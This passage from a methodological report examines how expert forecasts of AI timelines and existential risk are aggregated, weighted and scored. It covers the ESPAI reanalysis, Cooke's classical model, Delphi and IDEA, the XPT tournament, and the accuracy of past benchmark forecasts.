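Merging the questions only partly explains the new dates. If he had merged them but kept the mean, the 80% date would fall between the original curves' dates of 2110 and 2843. It is 2103, so switching to the median must have made it earlier. Both changes make the 20% date later than the original HLMI date of 2031.

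The median has this effect because the answers are lopsided. A large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability of arriving by 2040 or 2060, while a few give it a high one, which raises the mean well above the median. Most consider FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority doubt it, which pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, making it look more confident. The same pattern appears in every milestone that Adamczewski examined.

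This extra confidence is a reason to be wary of the median. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. When a panel is split like this, the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change their minds. The mean changes gradually and shows that the panel is divided, although it may match nobody's opinion.

Adamczewski doesn't claim that the median is more accurate. He rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low", and chose it for a convenient property: it gives the same curve whether he takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. If half of the respondents give at least a 30% chance by 2050, then half of them also reach 30% by 2050. (With an even number of respondents the results can differ slightly, and with only two the median is just the mean, so the property doesn't help with experts A and B.)

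He is much more confident about his other changes. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, which have a minimal effect, and moderate confidence in merging HLMI and FAOL, which greatly affects how people understand the results. Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from two debatable choices, so an official should not treat the later date as a correction of the earlier one.

The geometric mean of odds isn't a workable alternative here because it fails at probabilities of 0% and 100%. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to those values that they can't be distinguished from them numerically. Rounding also gives undue weight to forecasters who are sure of an early arrival, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

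Here too, the result depends on the cutoffs used to replace extreme values. Adamczewski found that if he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean. These would be strange cutoffs for ESPAI, which asks half its respondents when the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

### One headline or two

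Adamczewski argues for merging HLMI and FAOL mostly because readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. He looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six got the earlier forecast without learning that a nearly identical question had produced a date almost 70 years later.

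Seven articles are a small sample, and other reports have done better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses 2047 as the survey's main result but mentions the 69-year gap among the limitations. Portfolio's article on the 2024 round leads with the HLMI date but also gives the FAOL date.

Adamczewski also argues from consistency. The original researchers already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although the two versions give 50% dates for HLMI that are 17 years apart. If large differences between versions of a question ruled out merging, the researchers would have to report these two sets of answers separately too.

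A merged date depends heavily on its weights. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal influence. Pooling all the answers without resampling would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and produced an earlier curve. Neither weighting is obviously right, because nobody knows why the answers to the two questions differ. If many respondents misread one of the questions, merging mixes their error into the better forecast.

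Grace and colleagues kept the two results separate in the peer-reviewed version of their paper in October 2025, after the reanalysis had appeared. This seems right for a government, which can work with two numbers. The merged curve is still useful for a newspaper or a chart with room for only one line, if the caption mentions the two questions. Readers who prefer a different curve type, weighting or averaging method can try it with the code announced in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

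### The band around the curve

The ESPAI papers draw a narrow band around each group curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. Researchers get such a band by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly resample their respondents, recalculate the mean curve each time, and mark the range that contains 95% of the results. The band therefore shows only sampling error. Grace and colleagues point out that it was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, not because their forecasts had converged.

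The band is much narrower than the range of expert opinion, so a reader who confuses the two will greatly underestimate how much experts disagree. In the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, the mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7%. About 850 people answered that version, so the 95% margin of error on the mean can't be much more than three percentage points either way. But the middle 70% of the answers ran from 4% to 75%.

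Instead of the band, Adamczewski shades the area that contains the middle half of the individual curves, which leaves half of the researchers outside it. In his merged data, this area runs from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048 and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. He tried wider ranges, but one that contained 95% of the curves would have covered almost the entire chart.

Some of this spread comes from how the questions were asked, because the merged data contain four combinations of wording and answer format. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But the range from 4% to 75% comes from people who answered the same question in the same format, so much of the disagreement must be real.

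He suggests reporting the range of answers along with two points on the curve. A briefing could read: "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers about when machines could do all human tasks or jobs, the combined forecast was a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But a quarter of the individual forecasts gave 1% or less by 2048, and another quarter gave 60% or more." The example uses the word "forecasts" because no respondent answered a question about 2048 and these percentages come from the fitted curves.

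## Weighting experts and letting them confer

The averages in the last two sections give every expert the same weight. An analyst can instead measure how well each expert judges and give the better ones more weight, or let the panel exchange evidence before combining its answers. Judgment can only be measured on questions that will soon be resolved, and there are few of these about the AI outcomes that worry governments most. Exchanging evidence helps only if experts are willing to change their minds, and very few did during four months of organised argument about the risk of human extinction from AI.

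### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Agencies have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease. Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) sets out the steps:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
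2. For each question, every expert states three quantiles, the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of not exceeding.
3. The analyst computes a calibration score. The three quantiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p₁ to p₄ are these shares, s₁ to s₄ are the actual ones and N is the number of questions, the mismatch is 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
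4. The analyst computes an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. If rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval i covers, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the expert's score is the average over all questions.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.
6. The analyst treats the weighted average of the experts' distributions as one more expert, scores it on the test questions, and picks the cutoff that gives it the highest product of calibration and information.

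Suppose two experts, A and B, answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For every question, A gives the quantiles 30, 50 and 70, and B gives 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

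B's ranges are half as wide, which doubles the information score, but four of the ten true values fall outside them when only one should. A cutoff above 0.10 would remove B. Here the analyst would keep B, because the 80/20 mixture is as well calibrated as A alone and slightly more informative. If A gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and B gives it 60%, the panel's combined probability is 28%, compared with 40% under equal weights.

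Weights like these can be unstable. If a single true value had been 41 instead of 39, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 and B's weight 44%. Real panels have the same problem. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recalculated the weights in an ice sheet study using different sets of 13 of its 16 test questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one set, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0% to 100%.

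### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them. The fair test is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets the weights using some of the test questions and scores the result on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) review earlier attempts at this and add their own in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

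Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 14 tosses about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

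Cooke objects that testing his method by leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who expects heads does better on the remaining tosses and gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast then gives only a 32% chance of tails for the omitted toss, which was tails. This is a flaw in the test, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on one answer.

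Eggstaff and colleagues avoided relying on one kind of split by trying every possible division of the questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions in 33 newer studies, and Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, including those 33.

| Test | Studies | Performance weights won in | Typical score relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | 9 | not given |
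| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

The score is again calibration times information, so the last column doesn't mean that forecasts were 44% or 63% closer to the truth. In the 49 studies, performance weights had the lower average calibration score on new questions, 0.43 compared with 0.54. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) They scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower.

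The gain in the accuracy of point estimates is smaller. Cooke and colleagues compared the median of each pooled distribution with the true value. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as an equal-weight pool of their full distributions did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling those. Performance weighting reduced the error of the equal-weight pool by only about 12%.

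Experts do seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, to see how much variation luck alone would produce. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by luck. Cooke co-authored both of the newer tests, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the evidence is good enough to justify trying performance weights wherever suitable test questions exist.

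### Test questions for AI

Some test questions for AI are easy to find. Experts could give quantiles for next year's score on a benchmark, the computing power used to train the largest model, or the length of task that AI systems can complete by December. They could also estimate results that a laboratory has obtained but not yet published. A panel would need at least ten such questions, and a poor set would mostly reward people who follow benchmark news.

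The method suits a small panel better than a mass survey like ESPAI. When the aim is to quantify uncertainty, Cooke and colleagues advise against sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings, and a ministry could feasibly interview 20 people but not 2,000.

It is much less clear that skill on these questions carries over to forecasts for 2050 or 2100. Someone who knows current systems and their trends can forecast a benchmark well and still estimate the probability of a distant catastrophe poorly. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that in their own field, too, performance on the test questions might depend on circumstances that don't apply to the questions of interest.

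The XPT offers a little evidence on weighting by accuracy. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. If that holds, weighting participants by short-run accuracy would hardly change the group's risk estimate. Short-run accuracy would also give no reason to believe either the optimists or the pessimists over the other. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so a direct test of whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy is decades away.

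### Delphi and IDEA

Experts who talk to each other can pool their evidence, but they can also defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts share evidence without this deference. Panelists never meet. Each sends an estimate and the reasons for it to a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary of the group's arguments and estimates, usually giving the median and quartiles. Panelists may then revise their estimates. The facilitator repeats this for a few rounds, often asking people with unusual answers to explain them.

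Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without knowing it, and lets anyone change an answer without losing face. But it doesn't stop people from moving towards the group's median. The five experts from the earlier section put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. If the facilitator shows them the median of 5% and each moves halfway towards it, the mean falls from 15.6% to 10.3% and the range halves, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the experts changed their minds because of the reasons others gave.

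The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, allows real discussion but doesn't aim for agreement. Its four steps are:

- **Investigate:** each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
- **Discuss:** the experts see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss the reasons, with a facilitator who draws out opposing evidence and clears up different readings of the question.
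- **Estimate:** each expert privately gives a second answer.
- **Aggregate:** the analyst averages the second answers, with equal weights or with weights from test questions.

Having experts give their second answer privately, after the discussion, matters most for limiting conformity, because nobody has to defend that answer in front of colleagues. Even if the probabilities barely change, discussion can reveal that two experts meant different things by "catastrophe", which can't be discovered by averaging their answers under any rule.

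### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT tested whether argument could lead superforecasters and experts to agree about threats to humanity. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described teams that would write explanations good enough to change other people's views "in the right direction". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

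The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's summary of its reasoning and revised its forecasts again. The researchers offered money for accurate forecasts on short-range questions, for persuasive explanations, and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

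The median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI were:

| By | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts | Experts' figure relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 times |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 times |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 times |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median probabilities of extinction from any cause by 2100 of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds. The medians for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years were 9% and 20%.

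The estimates behind these medians varied enormously within each group. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The expert sample was also unusual, because about 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts' 3% is therefore not a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general would say.

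### Why the argument changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the XPT would produce good predictions by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

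Some of this may be due to how the tournament was run. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered slow written exchanges, hastily written notes, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to a further comment, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so many experts missed part of the discussion.

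But people can also exchange all their evidence and still disagree if they start from different priors. Suppose both groups accept a new argument that triples the odds they give to extinction. Someone at 0.38% moves to 1.1%, and someone at 3% moves to 8.5%. Both have updated correctly, but their odds still differ by a factor of eight, and the gap in percentage points has nearly tripled.

Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general, which a better argument about AI alone would not settle.

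The Forecasting Research Institute later examined the dispute in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Among the 22 participants, those worried about AI put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Participants spent some 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the two groups again hardly converged. Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, and sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

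The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One crux was whether METR, or a similar independent body, would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen, so waiting for this evidence would probably change their view very little.

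The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the worried group gave this an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%). Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30% to a wider set of very bad outcomes, including extinction and cases in which AI at least halves the human population and greatly reduces wellbeing. Much of the disagreement is about timing. This fits the XPT medians, where the ratio between the two groups' forecasts shrinks from 200 for 2030 to eight for 2100. An official who hears that a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% should ask what period the figure covers before concluding that the sceptic thinks AI is safe.

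### Scoring questions that cannot be settled soon

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments fit existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have devised several ways to score people without waiting for the outcome, but all of them compare respondents with one another, so none can detect an error that the whole group shares.

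**Reciprocal scoring** rewards a forecaster for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who are trying to predict hers. If she thinks the other group will work hard to find the best estimate, the easiest way for her to score well is to do the same. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' estimates are also more accurate on short-range questions.

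The method fails when a respondent expects the other group to be wrong. If she believes that a risk is 10% but expects the others to say 1%, she will score best by answering 1%. A field can then earn excellent scores by repeating a conventional number. As with LEAP's scenario question, the survey should also ask for each person's own belief.

In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement, but their own views may also have been closer to the typical participant's, which would make the typical answer easier to guess. The scores can't separate these explanations.

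**Bayesian truth serum**, which the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honest answers to questions of opinion. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for the answer itself is

ln(actual share giving that answer / average share that respondents predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents earn further points for accurate predictions. Suppose the question is whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

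This relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the answer is yes will expect yes to be more common than others predict, so she expects to score best by answering yes. The proof requires a large group whose members share the same prior and differ only in what they have learned since. The XPT gives reason to doubt that this holds for AI risk. The method also rewards only honesty, so if every researcher has sincerely made the same mistake, it will reward them for reporting it.

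The **"surprisingly popular" answer** uses the same two replies to choose an answer for the group instead of scoring individuals. The analyst picks whichever answer is more common than respondents predicted. In the standard example, respondents say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, with 35% against a predicted 25%, and it is correct (the capital is Harrisburg). The predicted share for "yes" is too high because people who know the capital expect most others to get it wrong, and people who are mistaken see no reason for anyone to disagree with them.

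This method can find the correct answer when only a minority gives it, which neither the mean nor the median can do. It works only if some respondents know the truth and recognise the common mistake, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Also, if researchers who fear AI rarely say so in public, respondents will underestimate how many there are. "Yes" will then be surprisingly popular, and the method will choose it whether or not the fears are justified.

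## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. They have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects outside the laboratory. The AI forecasts scored so far cover a few years at most, so evidence about accuracy over decades has to come from forecasts on other subjects.

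### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than participants had expected on three benchmarks: MATH (contest problems), MMLU (exam questions from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Before these results, the two groups had given them the following probabilities:

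| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU that had already proved too low when its author evaluated them in 2022, the year of the XPT. The forecasters had thought scores as high as the true ones very unlikely.

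The XPT's participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about these two technologies, which may help explain why the groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

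Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms benefited from the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, a ministry that commissions a panel forecast should also ask for the trend line.

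Participants' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. More questions resolve in 2030, including a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

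### Forecasts for 2025

A group that expected much faster AI progress was better at forecasting benchmark results. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later reviewed the results. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

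| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of human experts. The first column overstates how much progress some respondents had to forecast. OpenAI's model o3 soon raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the survey several weeks after its release. The outcomes are also a little uncertain, because the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have done better.

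Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Some thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the XPT, a year of results did not show whose long-range view was better.

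The respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

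Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance for model autonomy, and it raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though the median respondent had given this only a 30% chance. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this result alone is weak evidence of a mistake. But many respondents had argued that models couldn't give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI thinks this turned out to be wrong. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped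 that category.

A good record on benchmarks is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI's effects on society. Benchmark tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, and forecasters can extrapolate from published scores. Forecasting revenue or public concern also requires predicting how customers, competitors and voters will behave, often with less data. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on such effects, which would help in both making and scoring forecasts.

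### LEAP's early results

LEAP's median expert expected the best 80% time horizon of any AI system to grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a system completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. In 18 days, the best horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months, and it had passed the public's forecast of 3 hours.

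The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours could still have been right on that date if progress had then nearly stopped. Their median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon looks harder to defend. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach eight hours in about ten months, in early 2027.

People who measure AI capabilities have made similar errors. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member says they predicted early in 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the old trend gave somewhat less than 20. Within about a month, they already thought the forecast was too low. By May, METR estimated the Mythos preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with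 its current tasks. Forecasts of longer horizons may therefore be hard to score even after the date has passed.

In an earlier LEAP wave, in November and December 2025, experts forecast how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition programming. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model without external tools solved none of them. The median expert forecast was a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

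A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one problem, and three different problems in total. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which just includes the experts' forecast of 14%. That forecast was too low for the question as written, which the institute will resolve at 33% or more, but the result is much weaker evidence that experts misjudged what the models could do.

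### The milestones of 2016

The oldest forecasts in ESPAI look more accurate at first. In 2016, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. A researcher who scored these forecasts in February 2023 judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, compared with about nine implied by the experts' answers. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 if their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times as close.

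The experts judged the overall pace well but were much less useful on which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI did achieve, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that share in 2016. For six of the ten tasks AI achieved, the experts' answers had implied only about a 10% chance of success by the time of the assessment. These included transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Progress in robotics and games was slower than the experts had expected.

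The score also depends on disputed judgments about which tasks AI had achieved. ESPAI defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year "if they chose to". No laboratory seems to have tried very hard to win at the game Angry Birds, so the scorer counted it as not achieved, although it may well have been feasible. An AI system had beaten 99.8% of human players at StarCraft but not the champions. After readers objected, the scorer changed the verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, which worsened the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. A chatbot released around that time seemed able to write good high-school essays, and counting that task as achieved would have worsened the score to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question.

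A critic of the scoring also noted that respondents in the 2022 round still expected several milestones to be about five years away. ChatGPT reached some of these a few months later, and at least one had clearly been reached before the survey came out. The good result for 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck.

### Many misses and one surprise

Most of the tasks on which the 2016 experts underestimated AI progress involve language or code, and so do most of the benchmarks on which later panels' forecasts were too low. A single development, the rapid improvement of language models, could have caused nearly all of these errors.

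How badly the XPT superforecasters did depends on whether the four AI results in the table were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, a record that would discredit almost any forecaster. If all four had the same cause, the chance could be as high as the 2.3% (about 1 in 43) implied for the least likely result, which would still be a poor forecast but not an unusual one.

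The earlier formula for forecasters who share evidence, N / (1 + (N − 1)λ), also gives the number of independent questions that a set of correlated questions is equivalent to. Here N is the number of questions and λ is the correlation between their forecast errors. Twenty questions are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.8, and about three if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high for benchmarks, since Epoch AI notes that scores on the five it reviewed tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

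More benchmark questions in the same survey would therefore add little evidence compared with questions from different years or of different kinds. Benchmark forecasts that came due in 2022 were too low, as were those from the XPT and from LEAP. That is a good reason to treat a typical panel's next benchmark forecast as conservative, but it doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount, because the 2016 respondents were about right on average and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated both SWE-Bench scores and public concern.

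### Forecasts over 25 years

For much longer periods, the best evidence comes from world politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

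Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. Errors grew with time in both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders.

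Combining forecasts helped most for 25-year forecasts. A rule designed to detect evidence scattered among the forecasters did best over 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters looking that far ahead may disagree mostly because of random error. This is another reason not to extremize long-range AI forecasts much.

The study shows that useful forecasts over 25 years are possible, but the evidence is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's, so the specialists' advantage rests on two or three separate events. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers deliberately chose slow-changing variables, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. Among their plausible candidates, about 12% of the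 nuclear questions ended in a change within 25 years. By contrast, AI's best 80% time horizon doubled during one LEAP survey.

The forecasts of nuclear war more closely resemble forecasts of AI catastrophe. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists had better scores over 10 and 25 years, 0.01 compared with 0.06 (lower is better). The researchers calculated that a single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed this ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

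### Telling 1% from 3%

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a long series of independent possible disasters, and another gives each a 3% chance. One of them is right, and an analyst wants to know which to believe.

If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, the disaster not happening multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which is almost no evidence. After 50 such forecasts with no disaster, the odds have shifted by a factor of only 2.8.

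The analyst needs enough events for the two forecasts to predict clearly different totals. If X is the number of disasters among n events, she can choose a threshold c and believe the second forecaster when X is at least c. To keep the chance of a wrong choice at or below α whichever forecaster is right, she needs

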